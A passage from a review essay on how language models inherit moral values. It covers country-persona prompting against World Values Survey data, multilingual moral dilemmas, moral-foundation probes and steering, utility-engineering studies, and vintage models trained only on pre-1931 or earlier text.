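Czolgowski and Iyasele described each group to the model in the prompt. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026), Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested whether the way a prompt mentions a country affects the model's answers. They asked four models 101 WVS questions in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt and Spanish with Mexico. One prompt contained only the translated question. The others also said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

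The starting point was always the model's answer in English with no country mentioned. In each cell of the table, the first number is how far the answer moved from that starting point, and the second is how much closer it came to the answers of the people surveyed.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.128 / 0.012 | 0.128 / −0.034 |
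| User's country | 0.166 / 0.007 | 0.150 / 0.018 | 0.168 / 0.038 | 0.169 / −0.007 |
| Role-play | 0.193 / 0.031 | 0.192 / 0.019 | 0.216 / 0.059 | 0.216 / 0.020 |
| Forecast | 0.261 / 0.073 | 0.209 / 0.019 | 0.238 / 0.075 | 0.255 / 0.034 |

Translation changed all four models' answers, but it moved three models' answers slightly further from those of people who speak the language. Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts worked about equally well. Forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the study recorded one answer per question and people in every country disagree.

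The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. This is partly because the models' English answers needed less correction for those three countries. But Qwen's forecasts for them were worse than its original answers, so it seems to have exaggerated small differences.

The models improved most on questions about religion and still had difficulty with questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 correctly placed the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average for religiosity, but it overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Perhaps what models learn about a society comes mainly from the contrasts that people often write about. Durmus and colleagues had already found that naming a country could lead a model to use stereotyped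 reasoning.

Models built for a particular region did not solve the problem. When forecasting Arab respondents' answers, Jais, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters, moved slightly away from them (−0.022), while the four larger models moved closer by 0.036 to 0.121.

Abels and colleagues also found that country prompts moved Gemma's answers in the right direction but not far enough. They got better results by replacing the country's name with descriptions of individual people's values, written from survey answers, and having the model predict how each person would answer other questions. Errors fell in most cases, especially for countries such as Ghana that are poorly represented in training data. The models could evidently predict many of a person's views from a description of their values, even when the country's name alone did not lead to those values.

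### Too little disagreement

A model can match a country's average and still misrepresent its people. Ziaei tested this with 10,000 answers that individual WVS respondents from 12 countries had given. For each answer, a model read a short description of the respondent, including their country, religion and general values, and predicted what they had said. Ziaei then compared the spread of the predictions within each country with the real spread:

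$$\sigma_r = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's answers}}{\text{standard deviation of people's answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 0 means that it gives everyone in a country the same answer. Among models post-trained by their developers, the ratio ranged from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although Gemini's answers varied more, it predicted only 43 percent of people's answers correctly, compared with 52.8 percent for GPT-4o.

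Even GPT-4o's accuracy was unimpressive. Always giving the most common answer to each question, without reading the descriptions, would have been right 52.6 percent of the time. Ziaei raised accuracy to 57.9 percent by training one model further on other WVS questions, but its ratio fell to 0.50. The ratio was 0.70 to 0.87 for WEIRD countries but only 0.11 for Nigeria, where the model predicted nearly the same answers for everyone.

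Always choosing the most probable answer explains only part of the loss of variety. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1, only 3.7 percent of the further-trained model's predictions changed.

Mishra and colleagues similarly found that models rating mathematics problems reproduced people's average interest better than their disagreement. When disagreement about morality is lost, the model's answers also favor one group's view. Most societies contain both devout and secular people, and a corpus contains writing by both. If a model gives one answer for a whole country, that answer usually reflects the view of the largest or most written-about group.

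### One dilemma in six languages

Moral dilemmas test judgments about what someone should do in a particular case, rather than the general values that surveys cover. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models on dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of the four sets of dilemmas came with judgments from English speakers and one with judgments from Chinese speakers, and the researchers translated these three sets into the other languages. For the fourth set, UniMoral, people had judged dilemmas separately in each of the six languages.

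The models' verdicts changed with the language. Farid and colleagues scored how well the verdicts matched people's, where 1 is perfect. On UniMoral, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain this, because for each score the researchers compared the models with people who judged the dilemmas in that language. The models matched the Chinese judgments best in Russian, not in Chinese.

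If models adopted the morality of the community whose language they were using, the six UniMoral scores should have been similar. But a low score in Hindi may mean that the models applied foreign values to the Hindi dilemmas, or that they understood the dilemmas less well, since most of their training text is in English.

The reasoning behind the verdicts varied less. Farid and colleagues examined the explanations of one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and had another model classify them by ethical theory. In five of the six languages, the most common type was utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences. In Hindi, the model appealed most often to duties and rules. An expert checked 40 of the classifications and mostly agreed with them.

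This agreement is less surprising than it sounds. Two people can both reason from consequences and reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what will happen or whose suffering counts. "Reasons from consequences" is also a broad label, and such labels tend to make moral agreement easy to find. Finally, the explanations all came from a single model, whose post-training may have taught it one style of argument that it used in every language.

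Farid and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of the model's answers. They used OLMo-2-32B, whose training corpus is public, and a tool that finds passages in it that match the model's output word for word. Only about 3 percent of the words in the English answers were in such passages, and the share was similarly low in other languages, so the model was not copying moral arguments from its corpus.

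About 97 percent of the web pages that matched English answers were in English, and 89 percent of those that matched Chinese answers were in Chinese. Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning can arise from quite different training text. Their method does not establish this, because a search for identical wording will naturally match Chinese sentences with Chinese pages. The model could have learned a way of reasoning from English text and expressed it in Chinese. They acknowledge that a match does not show that a page caused the answer.

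### Moral foundations inside the models

A model expresses its morality in its verdicts, but its representations may contain more moral distinctions than the verdicts show. Most studies of these representations use moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed to describe human morality. It holds that people have some innate moral concerns that protect individuals (care, fairness and, in later versions, liberty) and others that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity).

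In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for both the concerns and the groups in three OLMo models that had not been post-trained. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length and topic. All six probes reached 100 percent accuracy in at least one layer, though each was tested on at most 16 sentences.

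Each probe also defines a direction in the model's representations, along which sentences about that concern differ from neutral ones. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six directions that Reblitz-Richardson built in the same way for other concepts, such as verb tense. So the model distinguished the concerns but also represented something they had in common. This might be morality or emotional charge, which the study did not test separately.

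The directions did not form the two groups that the theory predicts. Care was most often closest to sanctity, which belongs to the other group. Six concerns can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and the predicted split never ranked above fourth. But the test was weak, as Reblitz-Richardson points out. With only ten possible splits, the predicted one had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck. The result is some evidence against the predicted groups, but it is far from refuting them.

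Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 larger models, in seven pairs before and after post-training. To find a direction for care, they averaged the model's representations of about 200 sentences describing violations of care and subtracted the average for a set of contrasting sentences:

$$v_{\text{care}} = \bar{h}_{\text{care}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}$$

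They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Posts about a concern scored higher on its direction than posts about ordinary social conventions, in every model and for all five concerns tested. The differences were modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations in the models without post-training, even though the researchers reported the best layer for each.

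These directions also affect what a model expresses, so they are more than by-products that a probe can detect. When Yu and colleagues added a direction to the model's activations as it answered a moral questionnaire, its score for the corresponding moral concern rose roughly in proportion to the amount they added. Subtracting the direction lowered the score. This worked in 68 of 70 cases.

Yu and colleagues also found groupings that differed from the theory's. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, as the theory predicts. But fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity stood apart from everything else in 12. Reblitz-Richardson had found sanctity near care, so the arrangement may depend on the models or on the sentences researchers choose.

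These models can depart from the theory and still resemble people. Yu and colleagues cite research by Atari and others showing that the relations between the concerns vary between societies, and that the two groups may be a feature of WEIRD samples. If so, the grouping isn't a universal human pattern that a model could inherit.

They also take the separate directions as support for the view that morality consists of several concerns rather than harm alone. This goes further than the evidence allows. The researchers chose the five categories in advance, and people use different words to write about betrayal and injury. A model would probably also have separate directions for tennis and cooking. The result shows that human writing contains these distinctions, which is how a model could inherit them, but it doesn't show that every moral thinker would need them.

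### Corpus or post-training?

Both studies of representations suggest that models learn moral distinctions from the corpus, before post-training. Reblitz-Richardson could track this learning because OLMo's developers published copies of the model saved during pretraining. The average similarity between the six directions was only 0.06 at the start, so they were almost unrelated. It rose to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then declined slowly as the concerns became more distinct.

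Post-training changes this structure differently across developers. Yu and colleagues found that it made care more distinct in one Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but made all five concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports a similar split in how models behave when personal preference conflicts with cultural norms. After instruction tuning, Llama allowed personal preference much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral followed cultural norms more. If post-training only brought out a morality already in the corpus, these models should have moved in the same direction.

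It also seems to cause much of the loss of variety. Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages of a published post-training recipe called Tulu 3:

| Stage | Spread compared with people's | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Final model | 0.60 | 50.6% |

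Instruction tuning halved the spread of answers and hardly improved accuracy. Some of the lost spread was noise, since the pretrained model's answers varied more than people's and its wrong answers were further from the truth. Even so, the pretrained model's overall distribution of answers was closer to people's than that of any other model in the study.

Political opinions may follow the same pattern. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe research by David Rozado in which most chatbots gave left-leaning answers to political tests, while models without post-training were comparatively neutral. But a model might give neutral answers either because its corpus contains all sides or because it has not learned to answer questionnaires and picks options almost at random.

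Values from post-training are still inherited from people, but from a much smaller group than wrote the corpus. Developers write the instructions, and hired raters choose between answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele argue that when most raters come from WEIRD societies, models will learn to favor the answers those societies prefer. This is plausible, but the base-model results don't yet show how much of the Western default comes from raters and how much from English text. Ziaei's comparison measures the spread of answers, which can shrink for a country whether or not the answers are right.

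### Do preferences converge as models grow?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models have consistent preferences of their own and whether these become more alike. They gave models hundreds of pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving some number of lives, and made them choose one from each pair. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. In their formula, the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

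$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma^2$ is how much that utility varies between choices, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models made more consistent choices, with fewer cycles in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Their utilities also resembled one another more closely. This resemblance looks like a moral version of the convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed for representations, but training on shared human text and similar post-training could explain it equally well.

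Part of the convergence might also arise because larger models choose more consistently. Randomness in a model's choices makes its measured preferences look less like those of other models. Suppose the underlying preferences of any two models correlated at 0.8. If repeated measurements of each small model correlated at only 0.5, the measured correlation between two small models would be 0.4. If repeated measurements of each large model correlated at 0.9, the measured correlation between two large models would be 0.72, even though their underlying preferences were no more similar. Researchers could correct for this by measuring each model twice, much as Conwell and colleagues did for human ratings of beauty.

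In the best-known result, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected that the model had to choose one option. When they let it treat the options as equal, much of the apparent difference disappeared. Bigman and Gray had found the same problem with the Moral Machine's questions to people.

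A forced choice can still reveal a preference. If GPT-4o had none, its choices should have split evenly once researchers presented each pair in both orders, and they did not. But a slight leaning that appears only when the model is forced to choose is different from a value that guides its ordinary answers. The leaning is still relevant to the question of inheritance because it must have a source. It is poor evidence, however, of what the model would do if it were free to treat people equally.

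### Wording, answer order and national averages

Survey questions force choices too. Wedgwood and colleagues told models to pick the closest option if they were unsure, but Gemini still gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the forecasting questions. Leaving those questions out could make a model's answers look more or less like a country's than they are. They partly addressed this by reporting how many questions each model answered, so readers can see which scores are based on fewer questions.

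Small changes in how a question is presented can also alter a model's answers. Khan and colleagues found that a model's apparent cultural leanings changed with the question format, and that its closeness to a culture on some topics did not predict its closeness on others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found that many models favoured an option because of its position or letter. When the researchers randomised the order, the models' answers became almost evenly spread over the options, so a model would seem to represent whichever population's answers were most evenly spread.

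That second criticism applies better to older models and to those without post-training. The current models in Ziaei's study vary too little, which is the opposite of answering at random. The instability is harder to dismiss, because it makes any single score for one model and one country unreliable. But it can't easily explain why different teams, using different prompts and models, keep finding answers closest to those of Western countries. If the results depended only on wording, the models' default answers should sometimes have been close to those of Ghana or Jordan.

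A national average may also be the wrong standard. In a country where half the people choose the first of four answers and half choose the last, the average falls between the two middle answers, which nobody chose. Comparing whole distributions avoids this problem, but a chatbot usually gives each user one answer, and it isn't obvious that it should give a random tenth of users the opinion held by a tenth of the population. Ziaei's measure is better suited to a model that stands in for survey respondents than to one that gives advice.

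Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia raise a moral objection to matching models to a population's views in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025). They tested five older models and found that the two least similar to WEIRD countries, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. A closer match to a population is not an improvement if it means repeating such views.

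Zhou and colleagues also used regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa, anticipating the objection that human rights are themselves a Western standard. However, governments wrote those charters, and their citizens may disagree with them. Three of the five language models under test also served as the judges, but their decisions matched a manual check 91 percent of the time.

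Wedgwood and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by treating their scores as descriptions. A high score means that a model's answers resemble a population's, but it does not measure whether the population is right. On that view, a model scores lower if it rejects the statement about husbands in a country where most people accept it, but whether it should reject the statement is a question for moral argument.

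## What changes when the training text changes?

Surveys and dilemmas can show whose moral views a model's answers resemble, but not how much of the resemblance comes from the training text, because nearly every current model learned from the web or from the output of models that did. A more direct test is to train a model on different text and see which of its concepts and judgments change. Researchers have done this mainly by changing the text's date or language.

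### How to build a model from the past

Vintage models are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its training text stops there because works published before 1931 are in the public domain in the United States.

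All of this text came from printed pages, so the developers used optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of pages into text. They then filtered the corpus with a classifier that detects phrases suggesting a later date.

They also trained a modern twin, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on a collection of web pages called FineWeb. Differences between the two models therefore can't come from architecture or the amount of computation, but they could come from something other than the date of the text, since web pages also cover different subjects from old newspapers and contain no scanning errors.

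### Why prompting is no substitute

Telling a modern model that the year is 1930 would be much cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gao and others in which such prompts did not reliably remove later knowledge. They were especially unreliable when that knowledge was connected to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a model might avoid mentioning the Second World War but still advise against buying a house in Warsaw.

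Even old spelling is hard to obtain by prompting. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text published between 1800 and 1918, when many newspapers wrote *komisya* for modern *komisja* (commission). Kocur also gave two modern Polish models a heading introducing an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper in the spelling of the time. They still used the modern form about 97 and 98 percent of the time. After four real passages in the old spelling, the figures fell to 45 and 77 percent, compared with 3 percent for Kocur's largest model.

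Those two modern models are small and can't follow instructions, and stronger ones imitate the past much better. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent earlier periods. When models had to write out their answers, the recent reasoning model Kimi K3 scored 85.7 on filling gaps in period text and 94.4 on knowledge, while the conversational version of talkie scored 6.3 and 22.6. Kimi K3's writing also matched the intended date more closely, with an error of 6.6 years compared with 12.6. The talkie models did better on a measure of human authenticity. When the researchers instead scored the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, talkie before post-training was best in every category.

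Prompting a modern model to imitate a Victorian is the wrong way to study inheritance, even if the imitation is good, because the model can draw on everything that historians and novelists have since written about Victorians. To find out whether a judgment depends on later text, researchers have to remove that text from the training data, which a prompt can't do.

### talkie and its modern twin

On standard tests, talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but clearly worse on knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions were about things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the different mix of subjects explain the rest.

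The style of the questions may matter too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) examined this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that depended on modern knowledge, then had Claude rewrite scenes from the remaining set in old-fashioned prose, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth. The table includes their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, and two modern ones.

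| Model | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in period style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |

When Claude rewrote the test in period prose, Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie fell from 15 points to less than 2. So an apparent difference in common sense can be largely a difference in how familiar the wording is to each model. However, Claude's prose may not match how people really wrote in that period.

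The most interesting result for mathematics comes from programming, which did not exist in its modern form in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones. In one case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the decoding function. It copied the original function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

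This suggests that talkie had some grasp of inverse operations and could apply it in an unfamiliar notation. The evidence is thin, because every program the vintage models got right was a single line or a small change to an example, and the modern models did far better. Mathematics books also commonly covered undoing an operation long before 1930, so talkie could have inherited the idea from them.

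The numeracy result has a similar limit. People in 1930 wrote numbers in base ten and favoured round ones, just as they do now. Both models were trained on text with these habits, so their similar numeracy does not separate what is universal in arithmetic from what is human.

### Earlier cutoffs and other languages

Several other groups have built vintage models:

| Model | Language | Text ends | Parameters | Corpus |
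|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | English | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX (a family) | Polish | 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 3.1 billion words |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |

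Training on a small corpus hurt TypewriterLM's performance. It scored 43.3 percent on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 55.8 percent for talkie and 77.4 percent for Qwen3-4B. Nearly 98 percent of its corpus came from Harvard's library, so it learned mostly from books that one university chose to keep.

Ranke-4B, a family of models built by a team of economic historians, is useful because its models have different training cutoffs. If a judgment changed between a model whose training text ends in 1913 and one whose text ends in 1946, researchers could look for the cause in the text from the intervening years.

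The Polish and Chinese models come with careful tests of whether a cutoff worked. Kocur's test used bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At 1 bit per byte, the model gives each byte (roughly each letter) a typical probability of one half, and each further bit halves it again. The largest Polish model scored 0.89 bits per byte on words from its period and 3.95 on later words, or typical probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.06. The modern model Bielik scored 1.39 and 1.26, so it predicted the later words slightly better.

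Kocur also gave the Polish model the openings of sentences about events later than its training text. The model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It wrote that Poland joined the European Union in 1669, as if this were a union of royal houses. Small models write fluent nonsense about many things, but this nonsense is informative because the model interpreted "union" as the kind of union its corpus described.

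The Chinese model was harder to build because the books carry no publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting corpus mostly stopped at 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century material.

For the second attempt, Liu had a language model classify most of the books one by one, and then tested the result on annals of the Qing dynasty that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The test compares the vintage model $M$ with a modern reference model $R$. If $h$ is the number of bits per character that a model needs for the annals of certain years, the score is

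$$\frac{h_M(\text{after 1840})\,/\,h_R(\text{after 1840})}{h_M(\text{up to 1820})\,/\,h_R(\text{up to 1820})}$$

Dividing by $R$ corrects for passages that are difficult for every model. Lüshi-1840 needed 0.96 times as many bits as the reference for the earlier years and 1.33 times as many for the later ones, which gives a score of 1.38. Other modern models scored about 1.00.

Liu then trained smaller models that differed only in their corpus. Adding court records from after 1820 lowered the score from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' predictions diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. This is good evidence that the text causes the difference. It also shows that the model's real boundary is nearer 1820 than 1840.

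### Ten disagreements out of twelve

None of these tests concerns morality. The most direct moral comparison is in a paper by Yakura and colleagues that is mainly about people. They asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to guess the moral verdicts of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who guessed talkie's became much less inclined to think that people a century ago valued kindness and honesty more than people do today.

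To obtain the verdicts, the researchers turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences (Appendix B). One question, from 1936, asked whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. Each model completed each sentence 25 times with a one-word judgment, followed by a reason of at most twelve words. The twelve topics included contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, women in high office and gun permits.

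The models gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve questions. For example, talkie's answer defended the death penalty because murder is so dreadful that no punishment for it is too severe. Another of its answers called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", which is closer to a prediction than a moral judgment, although the researchers had tried to exclude questions that asked for predictions.

Yakura and colleagues describe their items as a sample of contested positions, so the figure of ten out of twelve does not measure how far morality has changed since 1930. Four of the items came from a survey. The researchers first ranked its questions by how much public opinion had changed, then kept the question with the largest change in each category. A question on which nearly everyone agreed in both periods, such as whether one may rob a neighbour, had little chance of being included.

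The researchers also limited GPT-5.5 to two options, because 94 of its first 300 answers commented on the question without taking a position. Khan and colleagues had found that forced choices of this kind can make a slight leaning look like a firm value. Some of the ten disagreements may therefore be between a verdict from talkie and one that GPT-5.5 gave only because it had to choose.

### Did talkie sound like 1930?

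Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with Gallup polls, which existed for eight of the items. The verdicts matched the majority opinion on five of the eight, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because the poll question was about a specific case and the item was not.

This is weak support, because tossing a coin for each item would match at least five of the eight polls 36 percent of the time. The polls are also too late, since Gallup began in 1935 and some of the questions date from the 1960s. A mismatch could mean that talkie misrepresents opinion in 1930 or that opinion changed before the poll.

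Kocur looked for period attitudes in free text instead. Of the largest Polish model's 2,577 continuations of neutral openings, 320 mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, too few for a reliable rate. When the opening was the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of the models continued it as a newspaper column of the time, and one of them included the stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Because the prompt invited that kind of column, this shows that the models represent the prejudice, but not that they express it by default.

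### Conditions for a valid comparison

Yakura and colleagues set out four conditions for drawing conclusions from a model with a date limit. Their experiment concerned the effect on people, but the conditions apply equally well to a comparison of verdicts:

| Condition | What researchers must establish | Problem when comparing talkie with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts the model's picture of the period rests on | Surviving print over-represents educated, well-connected people |
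| Temporal integrity | That later information stays out of the whole system, including post-training | talkie knows some later events, and Claude helped to train it |
| Interaction specification | That the prompts and the choice of items did not create the contrast | The items were contested, and GPT-5.5 could not stay neutral |
| Comparative attribution | What else differs between the two models besides the date | Size, style, ability and post-training all differ |

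The hardest condition to meet is attributing a difference to the training text. GPT-5.5's developers also trained it to be a helpful and inoffensive assistant, and that alone could have reversed its answer about spanking. Yakura and colleagues point out that talkie's twin would be a closer comparison, but they did not use it.

It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the verdicts. One appendix refers to the instruction-tuned version, while Appendix B describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning. Perhaps one version gave the verdicts and the other held the conversations with participants. The difference matters because only the tuned version was trained with Claude as a judge.

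### Three languages and one story

Changing the language of the training text, unlike changing its date, can test whether a concept depends on how one language divides things up. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* compared three BERT models with the same architecture, trained on English, Chinese and French text respectively. The researchers gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, divided into 1,649 matching sentences, and averaged the embeddings of the words in each sentence.

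They then looked for the rotation that brings one model's embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers, closest to another's, much as one might turn a map with east at the top to match one with north at the top. If the rows of $X$ are the Chinese embeddings and the rows of $Y$ the English ones, the rotation is

$$R^{*} = \underset{R^{\top}R = I}{\arg\min}\; \lVert XR - Y \rVert$$

The condition $R^{\top}R = I$ means that $R$ can turn the map but can't stretch it, so distances between sentences stay the same. A rotation in 768 dimensions still has almost 300,000 adjustable values and could match some sentences by luck, so the researchers found the rotation using half the sentences and tested it on the other half.

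The correlation between the rotated embeddings and the real ones, measured relative to untrained networks, was 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last. Models with no training language in common therefore arranged the sentences in partly similar ways, especially in the layers furthest from the words. But even the highest correlation was low, and much of each arrangement was not shared.

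The English and French models were generally more like each other than either was like the Chinese model. If the shared structure came only from the world, models of related languages should not be more alike. The extra similarity may come from similar grammar or from European writers' similar interests. The French model's training text may also come from a different period, since the model's name refers to Europeana, a digital archive of European cultural heritage.

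The same study used brain scans of 112 people as they listened to the story in their native language. For each listener, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the embeddings of the model for that language. They then tested each formula against the brain activity of people who heard the story in another language. A formula fitted to an English listener also predicted activity in Chinese and French listeners, though slightly less well. Predictions succeeded in almost the same parts of the brain within and across languages (the two maps had a correlation of 0.974).

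The 97 percent figure means that the formulas worked in the same regions, not that all languages share 97 percent of their meaning. All the listeners had human brains and heard the same plot, so a species-wide concept would produce similar responses. The choice of story also favoured similarity, because it is a simple book for young readers and professional translators had worked to preserve its meaning. Translations of a legal code or a treatise on honour might align much less well.

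### Leaks, scans and modern judges

Vintage models have three known defects, which don't all distort the results in the same direction. One is later text in the training corpus, which makes a vintage model look more modern. One version of talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model can produce some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

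Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking models about historical events. Under a lenient standard, the tuned talkie could describe 53.3 percent of events from before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those from after it. For one tuned version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 percent. The rates for later events understate the leaks, because these models fail to recall much of what their corpora contain. If they recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 2 percent of later events would appear in talkie's corpus and 3 percent in TypewriterLM's. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an earlier one.

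Later text can enter a historical corpus because libraries often date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass for one from before 1913. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to such an error. They warn that leaked values are much harder to detect than leaked facts, and a few pages about that law could also contain later moral views. None of Liu's tests revealed the late material known to remain in the Chinese corpus. Kocur estimates that known later text makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the Polish corpus.

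Scanning errors have the opposite effect, making a vintage model seem less capable than its period's writing would allow. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary OCR text as from the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI-based OCR makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

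The usual error rates can understate this damage. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages from the Polish corpus by hand. In the 11 legible passages, only 0.68 percent of characters were wrong. The other nine were too garbled to correct, for example because the software had mixed the lines of two newspaper columns.

Post-training can introduce modern influences even when the training corpus contains no modern text. Levine and colleagues first post-trained talkie on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The final stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles after this process.

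Luo and colleagues reduced this influence by building TypewriterLM's example answers only from words in an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write the instructions and choose the examples, so this method limits their influence on the vocabulary more than on the choice of examples.

Leaks and modern judges should make talkie and GPT-5.5 more alike, so they can't easily explain why the two models disagree. They cast much more doubt on claims of agreement. If talkie and a modern model both condemned some act, Claude's influence could be a reason. Scanning errors cast doubt on claims of difference, especially in skill.

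### Comparisons nobody has run

Numeracy and basic language skills persisted when the date of the training text changed, and part of the arrangement of sentences persisted when its language changed. Knowledge, vocabulary and spelling changed with the text. Verdicts on contested moral questions probably did too, but the evidence comes from two models that differ in almost every respect.

Nobody appears to have tested talkie and its twin on those twelve items before post-training. Testing the models at that stage would remove Claude's influence and most of the other differences between them. The test should also include acts that people in both periods condemned, because only these could reveal a judgment that survives. Even then, agreement would show only that a judgment lasted for a century in English. Lüshi-1840 comes from a more distant tradition, but Liu released it without instruction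 tuning, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it assigns to different verdicts.

Judgments of beauty remain untested, but a vintage model and its twin could each choose the better of two poems, or judge descriptions of buildings and music. Obscure works would make a better test than well-known ones, since both models may have learned that Keats is admired. Styles that critics have reconsidered since the vintage model's period, such as ornate Victorian buildings, would also be useful. If the models disagreed mainly about those styles, that would suggest that taste depends on the period of the training text.

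In mathematics, researchers could check whether talkie has the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 that Fu and colleagues found in models trained on recent text. It should, because writers before 1931 also used base ten. A more revealing comparison would use the small Chinese model that Liu trained on books up to 1644. If Han and Siu are right that prime numbers reached China only in the early eighteenth century, its corpus should include divisibility but not the concept of a prime. A probe could test whether the model separates primes from other numbers anyway, but with 294 million parameters it may be too weak at arithmetic for the result to be clear.

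## What do systems learn without human text?

Even a model trained only on Chinese books from before 1644 learned from human writing. Other systems learn from games, axioms or measurements, with no human writing at all. If such a system reaches a concept that people also have, it can't have learned it from human text. People may still have influenced the concept, because someone chose the game, the reward or the instrument.

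### Chess learned from the rules

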